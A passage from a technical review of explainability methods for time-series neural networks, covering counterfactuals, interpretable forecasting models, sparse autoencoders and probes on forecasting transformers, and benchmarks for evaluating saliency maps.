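The new method and M-CELS both changed the label nearly every time, so comparing them is fair. M-CELS changed the signal about one sixth as much as the new method did, but its warping distance was about 19 times larger. Glacier's small changes are less impressive because more than three quarters of its attempts failed to change the label.

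The most important goal depends on what the counterfactual is for. An engineer who wants to know how close a decision was to changing needs a close counterfactual, while a nurse or mechanic who wants to see what a different case would look like needs a plausible one.

### Channels that must change together

Sensors on the same device measure the same movement, so a realistic counterfactual cannot change one channel independently of the others. Suppose a wearable's three accelerometer axes read (0, 0, 1), in units of gravity, when the person is standing still and (1, 0, 0) when they are lying still, because the device has turned. If the network relies mostly on the third axis, the closest counterfactual to the standing reading may be (0, 0, 0), which changes only one axis instead of two. But an accelerometer reads zero on all axes only in free fall. If the device turns during the window, the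 counterfactual must also show the rotation in the gyroscope data.

Some channels are calculated from others. In the smartphone dataset, for example, the preparation software calculates body acceleration from total acceleration, so it could never produce the data in a counterfactual that changes only one of the two.

Common metrics can reward these mistakes. *TriShGAN* (2025), which generates counterfactuals for several channels, measures sparsity by counting the changed time steps and signals, where fewer is better. By that measure, the impossible (0, 0, 0) scores better than the realistic (1, 0, 0). Many methods, including Native Guide, avoid the issue by working with one channel. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) also uses only single-channel datasets in its evaluation.

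One remedy is to copy all channels from the same neighbour over the same stretch. The readings then agree with each other inside the stretch, though not necessarily at its edges, but the counterfactual is less sparse. Generative models can learn how channels usually vary together, but their output may still violate the laws of physics. For an accelerometer at rest, engineers can check whether the combined magnitude of the three axes is still 1 g.

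### Summarising a model through examples

A counterfactual explains one output. People can get an overview of a model by looking at its outputs for a few well-chosen recordings. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose these recordings for forecasting models.

Their method gives each stretch of a signal several scores for importance. The default scores cover strong trends, values outside the normal range and sudden changes of trend. The method then takes the highest-scored candidates $C$ for one type of importance and adds the one that differs most from the examples $V$ already chosen:

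$$\arg\max_{e\in C}\ \min_{v\in V}\ \mathrm{DTW}(e,v),$$

where DTW is the dynamic time warping distance. It repeats this with the other types of importance until the summary is complete. The default scores depend only on the recorded signal, so two models tested on the same data get the same examples. The viewer learns about a model by comparing its forecasts with what happened.

Eini Porat and colleagues compared INSIGHTS with ProtoDash and MMD-critic, which choose examples that represent the data as a whole. On artificial data with four types of events, six examples chosen by INSIGHTS covered all four. With the same number of examples, ProtoDash covered three types, random choice covered one and MMD-critic covered none. ProtoDash also covered all four with ten examples. The test favours INSIGHTS because the events were gradual changes, sudden surges and values out of bounds, which closely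 match its importance scores.

A study with 103 participants gives better evidence of usefulness. After seeing six examples of a share-price model's forecasts, participants had to pick out the same model's forecast from three options. Those who saw examples from INSIGHTS were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for ProtoDash and the 33% expected from guessing. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The model repeated the previous price with some noise, so the study does not show whether six examples are enough to understand a complex network. Three intensive-care doctors who tried the summaries also wanted to know which measurements had influenced each forecast.

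### Prototypes and a readable forecast of machine life

Examples can also be part of the model itself. A prototype is a typical example of a class, and a prototype network classifies a window by comparing it with a few of them. A common design computes the score of class $c$ as

$$y_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\exp\!\big(-\lVert h(x)-p_j\rVert^2\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the network's internal description of the window, $p_j$ is the description of prototype $j$ and $w_{cj}$ is a learned weight. The explanation might be that a window counts as walking because it resembles two stored windows of walking. However, the network compares internal descriptions, and people looking at the plots may not see what the windows have in common. As Delaney and colleagues point out, prototypes also do not show which part of the signal separates the classes.

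Kraus and Feuerriegel (2019), in *Forecasting remaining useful life*, built a readable model from a sum of three parts. Their structured-effect network predicts how many more cycles an aircraft engine will run before it fails:

$$\hat{Y}_t=\lambda(t)+\beta^{\top}X_t+\mathrm{RNN}(X_t,\dots,X_1,t).$$

The first part, $\lambda(t)$, is the average remaining life of engines that have already run for $t$ cycles. The second adds up the current sensor readings $X_t$ with fixed weights $\beta$, so an engineer can see how much each sensor raises or lowers the forecast. The third is a recurrent network, which corrects what the first two miss but remains a black box. In the best version, the second part uses summaries of past readings, such as their average and range.

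In a test on simulated data from 100 engines, this network had an average error of 13.27 cycles, compared with 11.19 for an ordinary LSTM, 17.79 for a random forest and 27.41 for a forecast from typical lifetimes alone. By Kraus and Feuerriegel's measure, the lifetime curve explained 17.5% of the variation, the weighted sum 40.8% and the recurrent network only 6.4%.

These percentages suggest that most of the forecast is readable, but the forecast can be divided between the parts in more than one way. The recurrent network also receives the sensor readings and the time, so it could account for some of what the other two parts contribute without changing the forecast. Kraus and Feuerriegel limited this problem by training the readable parts first and the recurrent network afterwards, but the error rose to 16.21. The sensors in the dataset are also anonymous, so an engineer can see that sensor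 9 has the largest standardised weight but not what it measures.

### Familiar components for wearables

*Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make explanations of an existing network readable without changing the network. The method splits each signal into components that doctors already use and identifies which ones the network's predictions depend on. Heart rate, for example, is split into an average level and a variability component, and skin conductance into a level, slow changes and fast responses. The original signal must be recoverable from the components, as with the frequency transforms described earlier.

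Each of the $d$ components gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. If $x_w$ is the signal rebuilt from the weighted components, the optimiser minimises

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i + p\,\max\big(0,\ |F(x_w)-F(x)|-\delta\big).$$

The first term removes components, and the second penalises output changes larger than $\delta$, which Kuschel and colleagues set to 0.01. The method always keeps the average signal in the training data, so removing the heart-rate components doesn't produce a heart rate of zero. The method learns a mask, like those in the previous section, but the mask covers about ten familiar quantities instead of hundreds of readings. Kuschel and colleagues describe the method as model-agnostic, although their optimiser uses the network's gradients.

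In one test, a transformer detected epileptic seizures from wristband or ankleband data. The most important components were unusually strong movements and the average heart rate, which fits what doctors know about convulsive seizures. Skin temperature also had some weight, though it is not an established sign of seizures. Kuschel and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of how the data were recorded, for example with blankets over the sensors. A developer could investigate this before using the detector elsewhere.

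Removing all the components that the method rated unimportant never changed the transformer's decision, but this is weak evidence because the optimiser is already constrained to keep the output almost the same. Removing the top-rated component changed only 9.7% of decisions, and removing the top six changed 38.2%, so the transformer probably relies on several components together.

The choice of components limits what the explanation can show. Kuschel and colleagues combine the three accelerometer axes into a single magnitude, which discards the direction of gravity. That may be acceptable for seizures, but it would hide the evidence that distinguishes standing from lying down.

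### Does readability cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether a readable model has to be less accurate, and two teams have measured the difference. Kraus and Feuerriegel consider post-hoc explanations unreliable and accept a somewhat larger error to get a readable structure. Kuschel and colleagues prefer to keep the most accurate network and explain it afterwards, because every missed seizure can harm a patient.

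| Task | Linear model | Intermediate model | Deep network on sensor signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining engine life (error in cycles, lower is better) | 18.2 | 13.3 (structured-effect network) | 11.2 |
| Resting or stepping (accuracy) | 81.1% | 95.4% (network on summary features) | 99.0% |
| Seizure detection (accuracy) | 63.6% | 82.6% (network on summary features) | 87.8% |

The deep network was the most accurate every time, but readability does not explain all of the difference. In the two wearable tasks, the linear model received only the average of each component over the window, which erases most of the timing. The intermediate network also received only summaries, such as the average and maximum. It was not designed to be readable and needed SHAP to explain it, yet it was still 5.2 points less accurate than the deep network at detecting seizures, so some of the loss comes from summarising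 the signal. The 99.0% accuracy for telling resting from stepping is also probably slightly too high, because Kuschel and colleagues used the same people to choose the best network and to report its accuracy.

In predicting engine life, the structured-effect network's error was about 19% larger than the LSTM's but much smaller than the linear model's. Whether the two extra cycles of error matter depends on the maintenance schedule's safety margin. These results do not show that every readable design loses accuracy. A fair test would give both models the same signals and the same amount of tuning, and would include prototype and shapelet networks, which neither team tried.

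## Looking inside the network

Saliency maps, shapelets and counterfactuals relate a network's output to its input but don't show what happens in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies the activations, which are the numbers each layer computes. It aims to reverse-engineer the network's internal computations, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). In the wearable's transformer, each of the 192 tokens has a vector of activations in each of the 12 layers, so one window produces 2,304 vectors.

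### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a network carries the information behind an output. An engineer needs two windows with different outputs, such as walking (A) and standing (B), and follows these steps:

1. Run the network on window A and store all its activations.
2. Run it on window B and record the output.
3. Run it on B again, but replace the activations of one part with those stored from A. The part could be a layer, or one of the attention calculations that a layer performs in parallel.
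4. Let the later layers finish the calculation, and measure how far the output has moved towards the output for A.
5. Repeat the last two steps for other parts of the network.

If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the original outputs and $F_{\text{patched}}$ is the output after the replacement, the share of the difference that the part accounts for is

$$R = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_B}{F_A - F_B}.$$

Suppose the probability of walking is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If patching one part raises B's probability to 0.5, then $R = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. Unlike masking, patching needs no invented "neutral" value, because the replacement comes from a real window. However, the mixture of activations from two windows may be unlike anything that occurs in normal use.

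The direction of copying affects the result. Suppose that a separate part of the network handles each of the pump's two vibration sensors. If vibration at either sensor is enough for an alarm, copying one part's activations from a vibrating pump into the run for a quiet pump triggers the alarm. Copying in the opposite direction changes nothing, because the other part keeps the alarm on. If the alarm requires vibration at both sensors, the first copy changes nothing and the second turns the alarm off. Patching in both directions can therefore distinguish these two networks, which Shapley values could not.

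A difficulty specific to signals is that the two windows may not line up in time. A footfall may occur at time step 40 in window A and time step 57 in window B, so activations from the same position can correspond to different moments of a stride. Creating window B by altering window A, for example by flattening one channel, is safer because the rest of the movement stays aligned.

Mechanistic work on time series is recent. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026), which examines a large forecasting model, names only one earlier mechanistic analysis of a time-series transformer. In that 2025 study, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues examined a small classifier built for the purpose.

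### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A single activation often has no clear meaning. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property the network represents, such as "a rhythm of about two cycles per second".

Two activations, for example, can hold three features as directions 120 degrees apart. To recover a feature, the next layer measures how far the activation vector points in that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the results are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active with strength 1, each comes out at ½ instead, and if all three are, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at the same time.

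A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such features. It is a small network that an engineer trains on the activations of a finished model. If $h$ is a vector of $d$ activations, the encoder computes a longer list $z$ of features, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

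where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest features.

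Training does not label the features, so an engineer has to work out what each one means, for example by plotting the sensor windows in which it is strongest. A feature that looks meaningful is, by itself, weak evidence of what the network has learned. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. The engineer therefore also needs to change the feature and check whether the network's output responds.

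### Removing features from Chronos

Mishra did this with Chronos-T5-Large, a foundation model for forecasting. Foundation models learn from large and varied collections of data, so Chronos can forecast a new series without further training. It has 710 million parameters, 24 encoder layers that process the past and 24 decoder layers that produce the forecast. Mishra trained TopK autoencoders on activations from six places:

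- encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23
- decoder blocks 11 and 23
- the step in decoder block 11 that takes in information from the encoder.

Each autoencoder turned 1,024 activations into 8,192 features and kept at most 64 of them active.

To label the features, Mishra ran artificial series with known trends, seasonal patterns and level shifts through the model and looked for correlations. In encoder block 11, the most common label was an upward level shift, with 1,024 features, while only 45 features matched a seasonal pattern. In block 23, the last encoder layer, 1,439 did. Across all six places, 82.8% of features matched no pattern well enough to be labeled.

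For the ablation test, Mishra set one feature to zero, decoded the rest, put the resulting activations back into Chronos and measured the change in forecast error. The test data was ETT, a benchmark of load and temperature readings from electricity transformers. The error measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a range of possible forecasts with the actual value. In a second test, Mishra removed features cumulatively, up to 64.

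| Encoder block | Median rise in error, one feature removed | Largest rise | Error at the start and end of cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 and 21.54 |
| 11 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 and 25.32 |
| 23 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 and 2.73 |

All 392 single-feature removals increased the error, including 200 in a larger test of block 23. Mishra concludes that Chronos uses every feature tested, but the larger test casts doubt on this. Its 200 removals all raised the error by almost the same amount (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03), whereas features with different roles should have different effects. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction probably adds a fixed error whichever feature is removed. Comparing each removal with the complete reconstruction, instead of the original network, would separate the effect of the feature from the reconstruction error.

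The large effects in blocks 5 and 11 are harder to dismiss, because a fixed error cannot explain why a few features matter far more than the median one. Mishra infers that Chronos depends more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns. This is plausible for ETT but far from certain, because about three quarters of the features in block 11 have no label and Mishra does not compare the effects of level-shift features with those of other features.

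### A small forecaster without superposition

Yıldırım studied a much smaller model, a one-layer version of the forecasting transformer PatchTST. It divides each channel into overlapping patches of 16 readings and represents each patch with 16 to 128 activations. Yıldırım trained it separately on eight benchmarks covering weather, electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates and four versions of ETT. On most benchmarks, its errors were close to those published for a three-layer PatchTST, but on road traffic they were 5 to 8% higher.

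The autoencoders worked on the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately and has twice as many activations. Their dictionaries had 0.5, 1, or 4 times as many features as there were activations. If the network packed many features into few dimensions, the largest dictionary should recover more of them and preserve the forecasts better. Yıldırım replaced the activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and found that forecast performance differed by an average of only 0.214% between the smallest and largest dictionaries.

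Two further tests gave less decisive results. On the traffic data, many features in the largest dictionary stayed inactive, which suggests that there was nothing more to find, but on the other seven benchmarks at most 7% were inactive. Yıldırım also multiplied the ten most active features by five, which changed the forecasts by an average of 0.031 in standardised units. That change is small but not negligible compared with the model's typical error of 0.2 to 0.5.

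Yıldırım claims only that forecasting transformers can do well on these benchmarks without superposition, not that they never use it. This may help explain why simple linear models often forecast the same data about as accurately as transformers.

### Do the two results conflict?

The studies of Chronos and PatchTST seem to disagree about whether individual features matter, but they concern different models and measure different things.

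| | Mishra | Yıldırım |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chronos, 48 layers | PatchTST, one layer |
| Training data | Many kinds of series | One benchmark at a time |
| Activations | Mostly those passed from layer to layer | Those inside the feed-forward part |
| Change to a feature | Set to zero | Multiplied by five |
| Main comparison | Between features and layers | Between dictionary sizes |

Mishra did not test for superposition. The share of features that were ever active implies about 390 active features in block 5, 1,900 in block 11 and 4,400 in block 23. Blocks 11 and 23 therefore have more active features than the 1,024 dimensions, as we would expect from superposition, but an autoencoder can also split one feature into several similar ones. A model that has to forecast almost any series plausibly needs more features than a model for a single dataset. Both studies used ETT data, so forecasting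 that data does not require superposition, even if Chronos relies on it.

Like the small PatchTST, the wearable's classifier learns from one dataset. But Yıldırım's result may not apply to it, because recognising activities can require combining channels, and PatchTST processes each channel separately.

### Information that the forecast does not use

Researchers can check whether the activations contain a particular property instead of searching for unnamed features. They train a probe, a simple model that estimates the property from the activations alone. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) used probes to study how Chronos represents frequency. They gave it pure oscillations at fixed frequencies and applied the probes to its decoder.

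Their probes measure description length, the number of bits needed to encode the correct answers with the help of the activations. If $p_i$ is a probe trained only on examples before number $i$, the total is

$$L = -\sum_i \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid h_i).$$

With four equally common frequencies, guessing takes 2 bits per example, while a probe that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 takes only 0.15 bits. A low total number of bits means the frequency is easy to extract from the activations. Pagani and colleagues found that the quality of the representation depends on the frequency and may deteriorate in parts of the range. Pure oscillations are a useful first test, but real machine vibration contains many frequencies and noise.

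A successful probe still leaves open whether the model uses the information. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested this on nine foundation models, using artificial series with known properties such as slope, frequency and rate of decay. They measured two things:

- **Accessibility** is how well a probe recovers the property from the activations, relative to a reference estimator that already has the formula of the series and its other settings. A value of 1 means that the probe does equally well.
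- **Forecast response** is how much the forecast changes when only that property changes. If $\Delta y$ is the correct change and $\Delta\hat y$ is the model's change, both with their averages removed, the response is $\langle \Delta\hat y,\Delta y\rangle / \lVert\Delta y\rVert^2$. Yang and colleagues then divide it by the response of a reference forecaster. A value of 1 matches the reference, and a negative value means that the forecast moves in the wrong direction.

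Accessibility exceeded 0.95 in 42 of the 63 combinations of model and property, but the median forecast response across all 63 was only 0.46. A probe could recover the slope of a trend almost perfectly in eight of the nine models, yet in three of those eight, making the slope steeper moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Chronos-2, a newer Chronos model, had the highest accessibility (0.80) and response (0.64) for the frequency of a simple oscillation.

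Yang and colleagues looked for the reason by editing the activations directly. They used gradients to find a small edit that should produce the correct response, and these edits worked almost perfectly, with a median response of 1.00. Changing the input moved the activations in a nearly unrelated direction (median cosine similarity 0.028), and about 99.6% of that movement had no effect on the forecast, to a first approximation. The models could therefore produce the right forecasts, but changing the input did not move the activations in a way that later layers used.

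The gap persisted when they added trends and oscillations to real ETT data. The median correlation between the probes' estimates and the true values was 0.94, but the median response was −0.50 for trends and 0.36 for oscillations. With the strongest added trends, the response reached 0.89 on electricity data and 0.71 on weather data, so the result depends heavily on the background signal. An engineer who can read walking speed from the activations of the wearable's classifier would still have to show that the classifier uses it.

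### Autoencoders designed for time series

Ordinary sparse autoencoders treat every activation vector separately and ignore its channel and its neighbours in time. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, add both kinds of structure. Their autoencoder rebuilds a vector from channel $c$ as

$$\hat h = D^{\text{sh}}z^{\text{sh}} + D^{\text{priv}}_c z^{\text{priv}} + b.$$

All channels share the first dictionary, while the second belongs to channel $c$. In the wearable, a shared feature could represent a sudden peak in any channel, and a private one could represent a pattern found only in one gyroscope axis. A gate determines whether a feature is active, and a separate calculation sets its strength. Training also penalises features that switch on or off between neighbouring patches with similar signals.

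Liu and Xie propose a set of six checks called TSEVAL:

- Does the autoencoder preserve the activations?
- Does each feature occur in a consistent context, such as one channel?
- Does its strength follow a measurable property of the signal, such as slope or volatility?
- Does the forecast change when the feature is set to zero?
- Does subtracting the feature directly from the original activations have a similar effect?
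- Do the features add anything to saliency and occlusion scores?

The fourth check compares the forecast with one from the complete reconstruction, which avoids the fixed error that probably affected Mishra's results.

Liu and Xie tested TSAE on PatchTST with three ETT datasets. Replacing PatchTST's activations with TSAE's reconstruction disturbed the forecasts 4.3 to 26.4% less than the best of four other autoencoders did. This comparison is biased towards TSAE because only TSAE had a final round of training to preserve the forecasts. TSAE also did worse than a simpler gated autoencoder on DLinear, a linear forecasting model. Better reconstruction did not make TSAE's features easier to interpret, since they did not consistently follow slope or volatility more closely than the other autoencoders' features did.

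Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, address irregular hospital records. They limit each feature to a few variables and up to four periods, or "islands". An island centred on time $\mu$ with width $\sigma$ weights the feature by

$$g(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A feature might represent falling blood pressure together with a rising dose of medication over several hours. A second network selects the islands that matter for a prediction.

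Yeo and colleagues tested the method on five types of network, using 48-hour intensive care records with over 130 variables. They replaced the measurements ranked most important with the patient's nearest other values and recorded how much the prediction changed. On four of the five networks, their method found the most influential measurements. For one transformer, it scored 0.086, compared with 0.063 for the best competing method. On the fifth network, STraTS, it scored 0.016, while a gradient-based method scored 0.071. Yeo and colleagues attribute the failure to the way STraTS mixes information from different variables.

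The islands hardly affected these scores, but removing the limit of a few variables per feature lowered them by 58 to 75%. The islands and the grouping of variables by organ system mainly made the features more readable. A language model wrote the feature labels, and four clinicians gave a sample of 30 labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Without the labels, the explanations were no longer clearly better than ordinary attribution scores.

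### How much of this work used sensor classifiers

Most of these studies analysed forecasting models. Benchmarks such as ETT and the weather data contain sensor readings, but the models predict future values instead of recognising an activity or a fault. Yeo and colleagues used classifiers, but for hospital records. Of the studies whose results are described in detail here, only TimeSAE explained a classifier of wearable data, and its method does not look inside the network.

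TimeSAE applies its autoencoder to the input window. If $E$ is the encoder and $g$ the decoder, the main part of its objective is

$$\lVert x-g(E(x))\rVert^2 + \eta\lVert E(x)\rVert_0 + \lVert F(x)-F(g(E(x)))\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert E(x)\rVert_0$ counts the active features. The third term requires the rebuilt window to get the same output from the classifier as the original. Oublal and colleagues report that faithfulness fell by 38% without it. They give this result for an artificial dataset, but the scores of the complete method are identical to those they list for ETT, so one of the two may be mislabelled.

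TimeSAE scored 2.15 on the activity data from wearables (see the section on masking), and CounTS came second with 2.05. When Oublal and colleagues moved the explanation method from one activity dataset to another with different recordings, TimeSAE scored 1.98 and TimeX++ 1.84. This suggests that TimeSAE's features are not specific to one set of recordings. But these features describe patterns in the signal that affect the output, and the network may represent the same patterns quite differently inside.

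It is uncertain how far the forecasting results apply to a sensor classifier. A forecaster has to track the current level and trend to continue the signal, while a classifier can discard both if they do not help separate the classes.

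## Testing whether an explanation is correct

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's output for a real recording, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They can create artificial data with informative readings in known positions and check whether the explanation identifies them. They can also remove the readings the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the network's performance falls. Of the 52 metrics in the software that Peter and colleagues reviewed, 15 compare explanations with known answers and 27 change the input.

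### Comparing explanations with known positions

To create test data, researchers usually generate background noise and add a pattern, such as a short pulse, to part of it. The ground truth is a mask with a 1 for each reading that contains the pattern and a 0 for the rest. Until recently, each team wrote its own code for this. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that generates such series and records the masks automatically.

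Suppose a small window has 10 time steps and 4 channels, or 40 cells, and the pattern covers 10 of them. An explanation highlights 8 cells, and 6 of these belong to the pattern. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are informative, and recall is the share of informative cells that the explanation highlights:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6.$$

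Both numbers depend on how many cells count as highlighted. If we highlight all 40, recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 0.25. Researchers therefore vary the cutoff and calculate the area under the curve of precision against recall. A random ranking gets an area of about 0.25 here, the share of cells that are informative. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, correct for this by calculating

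$$\frac{\text{area} - \text{share of informative cells}}{1 - \text{share of informative cells}},$$

which is about 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. An area of 0.7 in the example would become 0.6.

The mask describes the data, but the network may not use every cell in the mask. If the network recognises the pattern from only 6 of the 10 cells, a perfectly faithful explanation has a recall of 0.6, the same as an explanation that overlooked four cells when the network used all 10. One remedy is to explain a network built by hand, whose designer knows what it uses, as Kechris and colleagues did with their two frequency filters. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines the importance of each input through interventions (deliberate changes to the input).

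### Removing the highest-ranked readings

Removal tests also work on real recordings. The tester replaces the highest-ranked reading with a neutral value, then the second-highest and so on, and records the network's output after each step. A useful control is to repeat this from the other end of the ranking. The degradation score that Baer and colleagues use compares the two sequences:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{low}} - p_i^{\text{high}}\big),$$

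where $p_i^{\text{high}}$ is the probability of the class after removing the $i$ highest-ranked readings and $p_i^{\text{low}}$ is the probability after removing the $i$ lowest-ranked ones. Suppose the probability of walking falls to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 as the top three readings disappear, but only to 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 when the bottom three do. The score is then (0.2 + 0.45 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.42. A random ranking would score about 0.

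Without such a control, a large drop can be misleading, because the output may fall no matter which readings the tester removes. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) presents evidence that the most common removal metric, which measures only the effect of removing relevant readings, is misleading on time series.

Removal tests, like masking, may also produce windows unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers retrain the network to avoid this. *TimeSliver* (2026), for example, sets all but the highest-ranked time points to zero in both the training and test data, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. But this tests a different model from the one being explained. High accuracy shows that the remaining readings contain information about the class, which the original model may not have used. The positions of the zeros could also reveal the class.

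In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) propose an evaluation procedure that aims to avoid retraining the model, giving it unfamiliar inputs or relying on human judgement. They also designed an artificial dataset with known informative features and adjustable difficulty.

### A benchmark with 70 artificial datasets

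In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) combined both tests in what they describe as the first systematic benchmark of saliency methods for series with several channels. Each of their artificial series has 50 channels and 50 time steps. They usually marked the informative cells by adding 1 in one class and subtracting 1 in the other. They placed these cells in ten layouts, including the following.

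| Layout | Where the informative cells are |
|---|---|
| Middle box | A block in the middle of the series |
| Moving box | A block whose position changes from sample to sample |
| Rare time | Most channels, but only for a short period |
| Rare feature | A few channels, for most of the time |
| Positional | A block whose position, not its values, determines the class |

The informative cells make up more than 35% of the series in the normal boxes, under 10% in the small boxes and under 5% in the rare layouts. Ismail and colleagues filled the background in seven ways, including plain noise, noisy sine waves and series in which each value depends on earlier ones. Combining the ten layouts with the seven backgrounds gave 70 datasets. They also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, treating each 28-by-28-pixel image as a series with 28 channels and 28 time steps.

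The researchers trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM variant that can attend to inputs from different time steps, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. They compared ten explanation methods against random rankings. Six of the methods, including integrated gradients, use gradients or similar backward calculations. Three replace or shuffle readings, and one estimates Shapley values by sampling. The main results cover only networks with an accuracy above 95%, so poor classification cannot explain poor saliency maps.

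The removal test used by Ismail and colleagues avoids two common problems. A few readings usually account for most of the saliency, so the test removes the readings that make up a certain share of the total saliency instead of a fixed number of readings. It draws the replacement values from the process that generated the background, which keeps the altered series realistic. This is only possible with artificial data, because nobody knows the exact process behind a real recording.

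They calculated weighted precision and recall by adding up the cells' scores instead of counting the cells. In the earlier example, suppose the scores of the six correctly highlighted cells add up to 5.4, those of the two wrongly highlighted cells to 0.6, and those of the four missed cells also to 0.6. Weighted precision and recall are then both 5.4/6, or 0.9. Missed cells always have lower scores than highlighted ones, so weighted recall tends to be higher than recall based on counts.

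Most combinations of network and method failed to identify the informative cells. They often found the right time steps but then highlighted nearly all the channels at those steps, including uninformative ones. For the wearable, a map like this could show when a fall happened but not whether the accelerometer or the gyroscope revealed it. Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the explanation method. For the LSTM, removing the readings that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as removing readings at random.

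The two tests also disagreed. The methods whose top-ranked readings caused the steepest drop in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

Ismail and colleagues presented the same data in different forms to find out why methods that work on images failed here. When a convolutional network received the whole series as an image, the saliency maps marked the right cells. The maps were also readable when the TCN received an MNIST digit as a single channel with 784 time steps, but not when the digit was split into two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps. They conclude that saliency methods fail when the data has both a time dimension and multiple channels, although they could not identify the mathematical reason. They do not recommend treating every series as an image, because this often makes the model less accurate.

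The benchmark may make the methods look worse than they are on some sensor data. The evidence the methods must find is usually a constant shift in otherwise independent channels, whereas the axes of an accelerometer move together. Some later results were also better. Two teams measured a precision above 0.9 for integrated gradients on the artificial three-channel series in the section on masking. The warning about channels still matters for the wearable, because its maps have to separate six channels.

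### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Since the methods usually found the right time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring times and channels separately. Their procedure, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), works on top of any saliency method. Let $R(X)$ be that method's map for window $X$, and let $X^{(t)}$ be the same window with all channels at time step $t$ set to zero. The first step measures how much the whole map changes:

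$$\Delta_t = \sum_{t',c'}\big|R_{t',c'}(X) - R_{t',c'}(X^{(t)})\big|.$$

The second step looks only at time steps where $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. It sets one channel $c$ at one time step to zero, which gives the window $X^{(t,c)}$, and measures the change again:

$$\Delta_{t,c} = \sum_{t',c'}\big|R_{t',c'}(X) - R_{t',c'}(X^{(t,c)})\big|.$$

For all other time steps, $\Delta_{t,c}$ is zero. The final score is the product

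$$\mathrm{TSR}_{t,c} = \Delta_t\,\Delta_{t,c}.$$

These formulas follow the written description of the method. The notation in the published algorithm instead removes channel $c$ at every time step, so programmers could implement TSR in two ways.

The table shows results for the TCN. A higher area under the precision-recall curve is better, while a lower area under the accuracy curve is better because it means accuracy fell faster when the highest-ranked readings were removed.

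| Method | Middle box: precision-recall | Middle box: accuracy | Moving box: precision-recall | Moving box: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, and Deep SHAP estimates Shapley values with a backward pass. TSR improved the plain gradient on every measure, but the resulting maps are still far from reliable, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.399. TSR did not clearly improve SmoothGrad, perhaps because the noise SmoothGrad adds also changes the map.

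TSR requires about 205 saliency maps, compared with one for the original method, if its second step covers a tenth of the wearable's 128 time steps. A faster variant scores each time step and each channel once, which takes 134 maps, but it does not show which channel mattered at which time. If the accelerometer matters at step 40 and the gyroscope at step 60, multiplying the two sets of scores also highlights the gyroscope at step 40 and the accelerometer at step 60.

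TSR is also weak because it measures changes in the saliency map rather than in the network's output. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, so TSR combined with the plain gradient would give every reading a score of zero. Parts of a deep network can be nearly linear, even though the whole network is not. TSR also has the usual problems of replacing readings with zeros.

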